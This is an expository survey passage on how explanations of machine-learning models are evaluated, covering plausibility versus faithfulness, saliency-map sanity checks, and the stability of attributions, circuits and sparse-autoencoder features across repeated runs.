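An explanation can overlap with readers' highlights just because both favour sentences in certain positions or of certain lengths. In *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), who work for the company Glasp, tested programs that shorten documents. They used 120 web documents from a highlighting platform, each marked by at least 12 readers. Readers tended to mark early and long sentences, so a program that kept the first fifth of each document seemed to favour the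 marked sentences by 9.7 percentage points. When the researchers compared each marked sentence only with unmarked ones of similar position and length, the advantage fell to 0.3 points. A heat-map that tends to highlight the start of a text could benefit in the same way.

Researchers can also ask people, for instance by having loan officers rate an explanation from 1 to 5. This is slow, and the ratings depend on who gives them, so some researchers use a language model as the judge. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, gave GPT-4o six statements about each explanation, such as "This is a good explanation". GPT-4o scored each statement −1, 0 or 1, for a total between −6 and 6, and the researchers averaged three rounds.

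They justified this by citing an earlier study in which human and model preferences correlated strongly. Nakayashiki and Watanabe's data offer some indirect support. When GPT-5.4 ranked sentences by importance, its advantage for crowd-marked sentences was 19.6 points after matching, close to a single human reader's 18.2 points. However, they also cite Trienes and colleagues' study of 13 models, whose importance judgments correlated only weakly with those of 18 recruited annotators. They don't resolve the conflict, and they report that rewording their own prompt changed the result by a factor of two.

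Some plausibility scores don't use a judge. *LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) compared models' medical explanations with expert ones by turning both texts into lists of numbers and measuring how similar the lists were. An empty explanation still scored 0.31. *LExT* therefore multiplied the similarity by a factor for shared medical terms, which cut the score of one piece of gibberish from 0.88 to 0.

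### Keeping human judgement out of faithfulness scores

Jacovi and Goldberg warned in 2020 that researchers often confused plausibility with faithfulness. They described a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it.

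"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" argues that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in scoring faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. It also rejects scoring explanations against human-marked rationales, because these record what a model should look at, while a faithful explanation must also account for the model's mistakes.

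Jacovi and Goldberg also rejected scores based on how well people perform a task with the explanation's help. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, reject the others and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasons.

The argument about understanding applies to opinions about a model whose workings are unknown. It doesn't rule out using human knowledge when the workings are known. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues checked LIME against models that used at most 10 words per review. They knew from the models which words those were, so nobody had to decide which ones looked reasonable.

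### A strange model and a sensible one

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of a review by someone who enjoyed a film about the history of Iran but was disappointed that it was so short. A model wrongly labels the review negative because it associates the word "Iran" with negative reviews. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the label positive. A person asked to justify "negative" would mark "disappointed", so an explanation that highlights "disappointed" would overlap perfectly with the human rationale, and one that highlights "Iran" would not overlap at all. Plausibility would therefore favour the explanation that hides the model's prejudice.

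If the model had instead relied on "disappointed", the same explanation would be both plausible and faithful. The lending example has the same pattern:

| The lender's model uses | The explanation names | Faithful? | Convincing to a loan officer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Income | Yes | Yes |
| Income | Postcode | No | No |
| Postcode | Postcode | Yes | No |
| Postcode | Income | No | Yes |

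The officer's view matches faithfulness in the first two rows and contradicts it in the last two. If nine lenders in ten use income, picking the more convincing explanation would be right 90% of the time, but it would be wrong for the tenth lender, the one an auditor most needs to find.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, tried to show this with a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits. They gave the top left pixel the same large weight for every digit. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the Pointing Game score fell from 100% to 0%, because that pixel now had the highest attribution and lay outside the box around the digit. They regard the explanation as faithful in both cases. It is faithful to the raw score for each digit, but the pixel adds the same amount to all ten scores, so it doesn't affect which digit the model predicts,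 and an explanation of that prediction should leave it out.

Wang and Wang's other demonstration is more convincing. They took an untrained image network, VGG-16, which labelled 0.1% of ordinary photographs correctly, and altered the photographs to push it towards the right labels. The changes were too small for people to see, but the network's accuracy rose to 99.96%. A network with random weights has not learned to recognise a dog or a fish, so its real reasons must be very strange. Its heat-maps did look much worse than those for a trained network. As they argue, the explanation method would get a low plausibility score for this, even though the strangeness came from the model and the altered photographs. Wang and Wang do not show that the heat-maps were accurate.

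### Heat-maps that barely changed when the weights did

The danger of judging by appearance became well known through Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map is a heat-map that shows which pixels mattered to an image classifier. The researchers reasoned that a method for explaining a trained network should give a different map once the network has lost what it learned. They tested this in two ways:

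1. In the model randomisation test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back to the input. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time.
2. In the data randomisation test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. It memorised over 95% of the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

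They used networks for photographs, handwritten digits and images of clothing, and measured how similar the maps were before and after.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output as the pixel changes | Map changed: pass |
| GradCAM | Slopes at the last convolutional layer, which give a coarse map | Map changed: pass |
| Guided BackProp | Slope, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Map hardly changed: fail |
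| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided BackProp | Map hardly changed: fail |
| Integrated gradients, and gradient × input | Slopes multiplied by the pixel's value | Shape remained but signs changed: mixed |

The mixed results come from multiplying the slopes by the pixel values. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so their scores are 0 whatever the slopes are. The digit's outline therefore appears even if the slopes are random. The rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed high if the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but if they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. With a network trained on shuffled labels, Guided BackProp still marked most of a handwritten zero as positive evidence, which looks sensible.

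Adebayo and colleagues found that these maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model. A person who sees the outline of a bird highlighted can easily conclude that the network recognised the bird, although the outline may come only from the photograph. The equivalent in the lending example is a procedure that always answers "income", which would satisfy the loan officer even though the answer doesn't depend on the lender's model.

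### Disputes over the randomisation checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images affected the result. If a picture contains nothing but a digit, the right map for a trained network highlights the digit, but an untrained network's map may do so too. The two maps could match even if the method is sensitive to the model. They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label the pair by the espresso. Guided BackProp then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one, so it passed. The evidence is mainly example maps that readers must judge by eye. Yona and Greenfeld kept the principle that a method must depend on the model it explains, but suspected that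 the test is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the checks and an intervention test ranked methods very differently. When they covered parts of images with blurred patches, Guided BackProp and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, clearly beat the gradient methods. One reason for the difference is that the checks reward noise. A common measure of similarity between two maps, SSIM, includes this factor:

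$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

Here σ_AB is the covariance between matching patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. For two maps of unrelated random noise, σ_AB is about 0, so if the variances are 1 and C is 0.01, the factor is about 0.005. A low value counts as a pass, so a procedure that gave the loan officer random scores would do very well.

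The other reason is that randomising the top layers leaves part of the network working. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them can't either, so an accurate map should leave it blank before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past the randomised layer. In one such network, ResNet-34, the outputs before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated. A faithful map would then change only a little, and would score worse on the test as a result.

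Binder and colleagues also cite work showing that integrated gradients passes the model randomisation test if the signs are kept. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) similarly found that every method it tested was sensitive to random weights, except those that modify the gradients, such as Guided BackProp.

Researchers still use the checks, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the objections and runs the model randomisation test as a complementary diagnostic. For its own method, SplitLRP, the maps from before and after randomising the last three layers of VGG-16 had a rank correlation of about 1.00. This fails the 2018 standard, but the unchanged lower layers could explain some of the similarity. Sarpong and Commey describe the checks as necessary but not sufficient. That seems right if the two networks being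 compared use different parts of the input, because the map must then change. If they use the same parts, an unchanged map is no evidence against the method.

### What readers take a highlight to mean

A faithful explanation is of little use if nobody understands it, and experiments show that readers can misunderstand even a simple highlight. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), crowd-workers rated how important each word was according to a heat-map that showed the scores openly. Their ratings depended on the length of the word, the length of the sentence and how many heat-maps they had already seen. Correcting for word length and repeated exposure reduced this distortion. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, found that the colouring of neighbouring words also changed how important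 readers thought a word was.

In their paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness alone is too weak a requirement. They examine systems that DeYoung and colleagues treat as faithful by construction, in which one network selects a highlight and a second network receives only that highlight. A reader might take the highlight as a summary of everything relevant, chosen before the decision, or as evidence for a decision already made, but the system guarantees neither. The first network could make the decision itself and signal it to the second, for example by highlighting commas for one answer and full stops for another. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation, because the highlight carries information in a way readers would not expect.

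To see whether this could happen, they trained a separate program to guess the system's decisions from only the positions of the highlighted words. The program was right for 69% of film reviews with one system, where chance is 50%, and for 42% of news articles with another, where chance is 25%. The positions therefore carry information about the decision, but the deciding network may not have used it. Reviewers may, for instance, tend to put praise and complaints in different places.

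"Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution" raises an ethical problem with building systems to give plausible explanations. A person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, but such a system is designed to persuade them, even when the decision is wrong. The paper instead proposes "aligned" faithfulness, which requires the explanation to be accurate and the system to behave as readers will assume from the explanation's form.

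Jacovi and Goldberg propose a system that makes its decision from the full text, selects a highlight, and then checks that the highlight alone leads to the same decision. Readers can then correctly treat the highlight as supporting evidence, but it may still omit the main cause. If the film-review model also labels "disappointed" alone as negative, that highlight passes the check, even though the label of the full review depends on "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg accept that the highlight need not include all the evidence.

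### Being convinced and being able to predict the model

A better test of understanding is whether people can predict what the model will do. In forward simulation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017, people see an input and an explanation and guess the model's output. In counterfactual simulatability, which Chen and colleagues introduced, they guess its output on altered inputs. These are the results for a loan officer who applies each explanation of the postcode model literally:

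| Explanation | Convincing? | Correct outputs on file | Correct responses to single flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses income | Yes | 950 of 1,000 | 0 of 2,000 |
| The model uses postcode | No | 1,000 of 1,000 | 2,000 of 2,000 |

Forward simulation on the lender's file is output agreement with a person doing the calculation, so it has the same weaknesses. Asking the person to predict how the model responds to changes is closer to testing faithfulness under interventions. Both tests also need a comparison group that sees no explanation. An officer with no explanation would probably guess that income matters and get 950 outputs right, so the income explanation would have added nothing.

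These tests use people without breaking Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, because the score depends on the model's actual outputs, not on whether people think the explanation is good. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, since people may fail to predict the model either because the explanation is wrong or because they misread it.

### Whether the two scores rise together

Yeo and colleagues found a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness in six versions of the open model Gemma 2, covering three sizes, each with and without training to follow instructions. GPT-4o rated the explanations' plausibility. To measure faithfulness, the researchers altered the question, restored the model's internal states one at a time, and recorded how much each state helped to recover the answer and the explanation. The faithfulness score is high if the same states matter for both. On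 a task about spotting statements that defy common sense, this score ranged from −0.06 for the smallest model without instruction training to 0.51 for the largest with it.

They urge caution because of the small sample. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Larger and better-trained models may also write better prose and have more consistent internal states for separate reasons, which would produce a correlation even if plausibility were no evidence of faithfulness. Both scores also have limits. GPT-4o had to rate whether each explanation accurately reflected the model's decision-making, which it could not observe. The faithfulness score compares which states matter without checking what the explanation says, so an explanation that gives a false reason could score well.

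*ICE* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate explanations of language models, compared individual explanations within each model to see whether faithfulness correlated with overlap with human-marked words. It used between 351 and 493 examples from the sentence-pair dataset e-SNLI for each combination of model and method. In three models, all the correlations were between −0.018 and 0.033. With samples of this size, a true correlation above about 0.14 is unlikely, though noise in the faithfulness scores could still hide a relationship. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also notes that conclusions about faithfulness vary between tasks and models.

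The two results are compatible because one compares the averages of different models and the other compares explanations from the same model. When Shailya and colleagues tested six language models on medical questions, Gemma 7B's explanation of whether surgeons should transplant kidneys from elderly donors into young patients scored 0.87 for plausibility but 0.47 for faithfulness. Even if better models score higher on both measures on average, a doctor cannot assume that a convincing explanation is faithful.

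## Stability: whether repeated runs give the same explanation

A doctor who finds an explanation convincing may also want to know whether the software would produce it again. Researchers can measure this stability without knowing how the model works, by comparing its explanations with one another. The result depends on what they allow to change between runs.

| What changes | What stays the same | Example | Is one correct explanation likely? |
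|---|---|---|---|
| The explainer's random sampling | Model, input and settings | LIME draws new altered copies of a review | Yes |
| The data sample | Model and settings | Researchers search for a circuit with other prompts for the same task | Yes, if they want one circuit for the whole task |
| The analyst's settings | Model and data | An average replaces a removed signal, instead of zero | Only if both settings address the same question |
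| The model | Training data and method | A developer retrains the model with another seed | No, because the new model may have different reasons |

Some measures combine these sources of variation. The version of the 1995 consistency criterion that compares training sessions changes the model and the extracted rules together. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* separated the sources for LIME by rerunning it many times on a single data point, then varying the sample size and the width of the neighbourhood.

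Stability across repeated runs is different from sensitivity to small input changes. A program with no randomness gives an applicant the same explanation every time, but it may give a very different one to someone who earns £1 more. That difference can be correct if the extra £1 crosses a threshold in the model. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) defines stability by repeated calls under the same conditions, but calls robustness to input changes a similar notion. Sarpong and Commey include a stability measure in their reporting checklist. Two of their three examples measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so a researcher could satisfy the checklist without repeating a run on the same input.

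### Measuring the difference between runs

When explanations are sets, such as top-three lists or the connections in a circuit, researchers often compare two runs using the Jaccard index, J. This is the same intersection-over-union score used in the comparison with human highlights. Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. Two circuits of 200 connections each that share 100 score only 100/300, or 0.33. The Jaccard distance is 1 − J.

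For rankings, a common measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i\Delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of features and Δ is the difference between a feature's ranks in the two runs. If the top two of three features swap ranks between the runs, ρ is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

A measure of stability can hide a change that matters to the reader. If one run scores two features 0.31 and 0.30 and another run reverses the scores, the Euclidean distance between the lists is only 0.014, but the top feature is different. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that such distances could understate instability in the top-ranked features. Comparing only rankings can hide changes in the size of the scores, since (0.9, 0.1) and (0.51, 0.49) give the same order. *BayLIME* (2020) uses Kendall's W, which measures agreement among the rankings from many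 runs on a scale from 0 to 1, and also measures how widely each score varies.

Scores also need a comparison with chance. In an example that Hwang and colleagues take from German credit data, one SHAP run attributed a refusal mainly to the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. Another run on the same model and applicant gave savings, checking account status and credit history. The lists share no features, so their Jaccard index is 0. With 16 features to choose from, two random top-three lists would also have nothing in common about 51% of the time.

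### Why instability proves error but stability does not rule it out

Suppose that exactly one explanation, e*, is correct, and that two runs return E₁ and E₂. Let d be a distance between explanations, so that an explanation's error is its distance from e*. Going from E₁ to E₂ by way of e* can't be shorter than going directly:

$$d(E_1,E_2)\le d(E_1,e^*)+d(E_2,e^*)$$

Averaging over pairs of runs gives the average distance between runs on the left and twice the average error on the right. Therefore

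$$\text{average error}\ge\tfrac12\times\text{average distance between runs}$$

The average error of two runs is at least half the distance between them. For example, if the correct score is 0.5 and two runs give 0.4 and 0.6, the runs are 0.2 apart and their average error is 0.1. But a small distance doesn't mean the error is small, because a procedure that always returns the same wrong explanation has a distance of 0 between runs.

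In the lending example, the distance between runs can be small even when the explanation is wrong. Suppose the analyst has only the 950 applicants whose postcode group and income band coincide, and runs a program to find the one input that best reproduces the model's decisions. Both inputs reproduce them perfectly, so the answer depends on how the program breaks ties. The error is 0 if it names postcode and 1 if it names income, and the distance between two different answers is 1. A program that always breaks the tie in favour of income therefore has a distance of 0 between runs and an error of 1.

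| How the program breaks ties | Average distance between runs | Minimum error from the inequality | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, half the time each way | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Chooses postcode 90% of the time | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Chooses income 90% of the time | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Always chooses postcode | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always chooses income | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the program breaks ties at random, half the runs name the wrong input and half of all pairs of runs differ. If it always breaks ties in favour of income, it names the same wrong input on every run. This could easily happen by accident, for instance if the program keeps whichever column comes first in the file. Heat-maps that barely change when someone randomises a network's weights are an extreme case of explanations that are stable but don't reflect the model.

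The factor of one half requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, as the Jaccard distance does. The quantity 1 − ρ doesn't, because it is proportional to the sum of squared differences between ranks. If the correct order is A, B, C and two runs give B, A, C and A, C, B, each run is 0.5 from the correct order, but the two runs are 1.5 from each other. For 1 − ρ, the guaranteed minimum error is a quarter of the average distance between runs.

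### When several explanations are correct

The inequality can fail if more than one explanation is correct. Take the lender that approves anyone with "yes" on either input, and an applicant with "yes" on both. A program that must name one input that is enough for approval can correctly answer postcode or income. If it chooses at random, half of all pairs of runs differ, but no run is wrong. The derivation breaks down because it measures both runs against the same e*, whereas each run may match a different correct answer. If all the correct explanations lie within a distance δ of each other, what remains is

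$$\text{average error}\ge\tfrac12\,(\text{average distance between runs}-\delta)$$

In this example δ is 1, so the formula gives no information.

Instability is most clearly evidence of error when only the explainer's random sampling changes between runs. If the model is retrained, each version may have its own correct explanation. If the explainer's settings change, the runs may be testing different things, such as whether an input is enough to produce the output or whether it is necessary. For circuits, researchers disagree about whether there is a single correct answer, because several circuits in the same small network can pass every test.

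### Random sampling in LIME and SHAP

*S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME repeatedly on breast-cancer data and found that even the first three features entered the explanation in different orders. The main cause is the random set of altered copies, but Lasso's penalty also makes LIME more likely to pick spurious features. Drawing more copies helps, but the model has to run on each one, which takes up most of the computing time.

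Removing the randomness would take less computation. *OptiLIME* (2020) describes a variant of LIME that uses existing training points, chosen by clustering and nearest neighbours, instead of randomly altered copies of the input. The variant gives the same explanation every time, but it may approximate the model badly where training points are scarce.

Hwang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in SHAP, using five types of model and four datasets of 392 to about 46,000 records. SHAP fills in missing features from a set of background records, 100 in these experiments. They drew the background five times while keeping the model fixed, then varied the model's training seed while keeping the explainer's settings fixed. Explanations varied even for predictions the models made with high confidence. The background mattered more on the larger datasets, and retraining mattered more on the smaller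 ones, with some exceptions.

Summarising the background with cluster centres made the runs more alike. But the explanations could differ sharply from a reference that used all the training data, because SHAP was comparing the applicant with a different population. For the German credit data, the reference is itself an approximation. The researchers also couldn't fully control SHAP's choice of feature combinations, so some of the variation they measured may not come from the background.

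### Circuits found with different prompts and settings

A circuit search depends on a sample of prompts and on many choices by the analyst. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined both factors in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. The models had to pick the right name to finish a sentence, match a verb to its subject, or give a later year than the one in the prompt. The search methods came from the edge attribution patching (EAP) family. These methods use gradients to estimate how much each connection, or edge, affects the output, combine the estimates over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges.

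The scores varied across prompts before any selection took place. The researchers measured the exact effect of replacing the signal on each edge in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of these effects across prompts was often about half the mean. For the EAP estimates, it was often larger than the mean, so an edge's average score can depend heavily on which prompts are in the sample.

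They then repeated the whole search on changed sets of prompts, including 100 sets drawn with replacement from the original prompts. These are the averages over the models and tasks:

| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index between circuits | Circuit's answer differs from the full model's |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled with replacement | 0.561 | 44.0% |
| New prompts of the same general kind | 0.790 | 30.0% |
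| Paraphrased | 0.799 | 15.0% |

If each task has one correct circuit, an index of 0.561 means that the average Jaccard distance between the resampled circuits and the correct one is at least (1 − 0.561)/2 ≈ 0.22. The lower bound for paraphrased prompts is 0.10, but that doesn't show that those circuits are closer to the correct one.

Search settings could matter even more. On the year task in one Llama model, two versions of the search found circuits of 10 and 28 edges with three edges in common, a Jaccard index of 0.086. The searches differed in how they combined scores across prompts and in what replaced the removed signals. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts, so output agreement did not favor either one. On the name task, a six-edge and a nine-edge circuit shared one edge, but they are poor examples of rival explanations because each disagreed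 with the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. They also distinguish instability from the claim that several circuits are valid. Resampling may change a circuit because many circuits fit, because the sample is small, or because the gradient estimates are rough.

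### What two analysts would report

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether analysts with different but defensible settings would report the same thing about a circuit. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was again to pick the right name. Mahale committed to an analysis plan before the main runs and varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation. The choices included the rule that guides the search, the signal that replaces a removed one, the evaluation metric, the wording of the prompts and the seed that selects them. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

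One search rule crashed, which left 15,840 combinations of settings, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, described a large circuit in the early layers. The next, from 28.5%, described a small circuit in the late layers. The median Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.04. Having every analyst use the same evaluation metric lowered the rate of differing statements to 59.4%, more than fixing any other single choice did. Fixing the seed lowered it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

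Much of the headline disagreement rate comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, the rate fell to 27.1%. Random circuits of matching sizes disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the search found something reproducible. Circuits with 5,000 or more edges all gave the same statement, so all the disagreement came from smaller ones.

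Different sets of edges could carry out the same computation, but the circuits Mahale compared were not interchangeable. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, hardly more than their accuracy would produce by chance. Some pairs of analysts may still have been right about different claims, because the metrics included both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so we can't use the inequality to convert 73.2% into a minimum error rate. The settings that produced a circuit were also unevenly spread across metrics, with 52% using comprehensiveness, and the study covers one small model and one task.

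### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, propose a way to make any circuit search more stable:

1. Make 1,000 reduced copies of the dataset by deleting each example with a fixed probability, 60% in the main image experiments.
2. Run the search on every copy.
3. Keep a component if it appears in more than 95% of the resulting circuits and rule it out if it is missing from more than 95%. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the final circuit.

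They prove a guarantee for datasets that differ from the original by up to r additions, deletions or substitutions:

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

Here τ is the voting threshold and p is the deletion probability. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the fraction is 1.17, so r is 1 and the guarantee in the main image experiments covers a change to one photograph. Larger datasets allow larger values of r, up to 59 in the paper's tests, but each copy must then omit about 99% of the examples.

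The formula is easiest to understand when someone adds an example. The new example is missing from 60% of the copies, and the search returns the same circuits as before on those copies. A component that had 95% of the votes therefore keeps at least 0.6 × 0.95 = 57%, which is still a majority.

Anani and colleagues state a stronger result, that the component's certified status does not change, but this doesn't follow from the formula. For example, if a search always includes a component unless one particular photograph is present, adding that photograph would cut the component's share of the votes from 100% to 60%, and a new analysis would abstain.

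Certified circuits also did well on accuracy and size. On ordinary photographs, they reached 95% accuracy with 34% of a network's components, while circuits from the unmodified search peaked at 83% accuracy with 70% of the components. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the two accuracies were 94% and 60%. In GPT-2 small, certified circuits matched the accuracy of circuits from the unmodified search on the original tasks, with 38% to 75% fewer edges.

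Higher accuracy doesn't make these circuits better explanations of the network. The full network was right on only 7% of the ImageNet-A photographs, so a circuit that is right on 94% must disagree with the network on at least 87%. The researchers also tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on crocodiles.

The theorem doesn't establish their conclusion that certified circuits provably reflect the concept rather than quirks of the dataset. A search that wrongly selected the same component every time would also get a unanimous vote, as would the program that always prefers income.

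### Retrained models that perform equally well

Retraining can change how a model makes its predictions, as well as the explanation. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) studies the Rashomon effect, in which many different models perform almost equally well, by separately varying the initial weights, the order of the training data and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). As measured by four attribution methods, models with similar accuracy could still rely on different features.

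Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. Across 20 retrained versions, SHAP could rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. They prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete (without ties). If two equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, a ranking faithful to both must change between them, and a stable ranking without ties must be wrong about one of them.

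Their remedy is to average the SHAP scores of 25 or more retrained models and report a tie when the average can't separate two features. They also report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. A computer has checked their proofs, which confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions but not that real models satisfy those assumptions.

The averaged scores describe a group of models, when the reader may need an explanation of just one. If half of the lender's retrained models used postcode and half used income, the two features would have equal average scores, but a refused applicant needs to know which feature the deciding model used. The explanation of that model can be correct even if retraining would have produced a different explanation. Someone studying the data in general has more reason to use the average.

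Retraining the model and rerunning the explainer on each trained model can separate variation caused by the model from variation caused by the explainer. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) did this for 100 students in each of four online courses, with five model seeds and five explainer seeds. Importance scores varied far more between models than between runs of the explainer, and for two of the courses they hardly varied between explainer runs.

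In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) compared attributions for neural networks that plan delivery routes, using four separately trained copies of each of six designs. The copies agreed on the most important location only about half the time. They agreed on the most important group of inputs, such as time windows or vehicle capacity, 63% to 99% of the time.

The highest agreement, 98.5%, came from a plain attention network. Afifi also compared that type of network with a copy that had random weights. Disturbing the location with the highest score changed the trained network's decision 47% of the time and the random copy's 27% of the time, a ratio of about 1.7. The ratio was 3.5 or more for the other two types of network. Afifi concludes that part of the attention network's attribution comes from its architecture rather than from what it learned. Every retrained copy has the same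 architecture, so this part would look stable across runs.

### Sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds

Retraining a sparse autoencoder changes its description of a network's internal activity, even though the network stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed that sets the autoencoder's initial weights. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, those trained from different seeds shared only 30% of their features.

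The share depends strongly on the number of features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports these matches between two seeds:

| Features in the autoencoder | Features with a match | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The larger autoencoders learned many more reproducible features, but a larger proportion of their features did not reappear. The largest one also allowed more features to be active at once, so size may not be the only cause.

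*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a separately trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the network's activity and preserve its predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. But groups of them covered similar regions of the network's activity in every run, so they were not just noise.

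Two runs can find different axes that describe the same space. For example, two axes at right angles describe every point on a sheet of paper, and so do the same axes turned by 45 degrees, although no axis in one pair matches an axis in the other. If the network doesn't favour any particular pair, both descriptions are correct, and the distance between the runs is not evidence of error. But someone who labels a single axis and treats the label as a concept that the network uses could still be wrong.

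Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully breaks down a network's activity but doesn't give a complete list of the features the network uses. Even a feature that reappears with every seed may not be one the network uses. For example, Olah's transcoder learned a feature for a repeated data point, although the original model had no such feature. The feature came from the data and the sparsity penalty, which would presumably produce it again with another seed.

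### Do robust explanations lead to faithful ones?

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that a robust interpretation should help researchers find a faithful one, and that the insights robust explanations share should reveal something real about the model.

This argument applies to reruns only if wrong explanations vary more than correct ones. Suppose that each run of a program names the wrong input 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority answer from 11 runs is then correct about 99.97% of the time. If each run is wrong 90% of the time, the majority is correct only about 0.03% of the time, although the runs agree with each other just as often. Repeating the runs can remove random errors, but not an error that the method makes every time.

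Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) provide a little evidence for the premise in *From Behavior to Provenance*. They studied methods that rank training examples by their influence on a model. To test the rankings, they removed the top-ranked 10% of 5,000 artificial training tasks, retrained the model and compared the drop in performance with the drop after removing random tasks.

| Method | Rank correlation between runs | Extra loss compared with random removal |
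|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.008 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.002 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.001 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.70 | −0.005 |

The order is the same in both columns, so the more stable methods were also more faithful. But there are only four methods, and the extra losses for TracIn and TRAK are smaller than the standard deviation between random removals, which was 0.004 when the researchers removed 5% of the tasks. The last method had a fairly high correlation between runs, although removing the tasks it ranked highest did less damage than removing random ones.

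Lee and colleagues want an interpretation to hold on inputs unlike the training data, as well as across reruns. They imagine a translation model whose training data include male doctors but no female doctors or other men. A neuron that leads the model to choose a masculine word could represent either "doctor" or "male". They accept that both interpretations are reproducible and that only their different predictions on new inputs can decide between them.

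An interpretation that still predicts the model's behaviour when the text mentions a female doctor, or a man who isn't a doctor, has passed a test of faithfulness under interventions. This kind of robustness is good evidence, but researchers can't get it by repeating the original analysis. In the lender example, a single applicant with a high income and the wrong postcode can rule out the income rule, which no number of reruns on the other 950 applicants would do.

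## Models' own stated reasons as a test case

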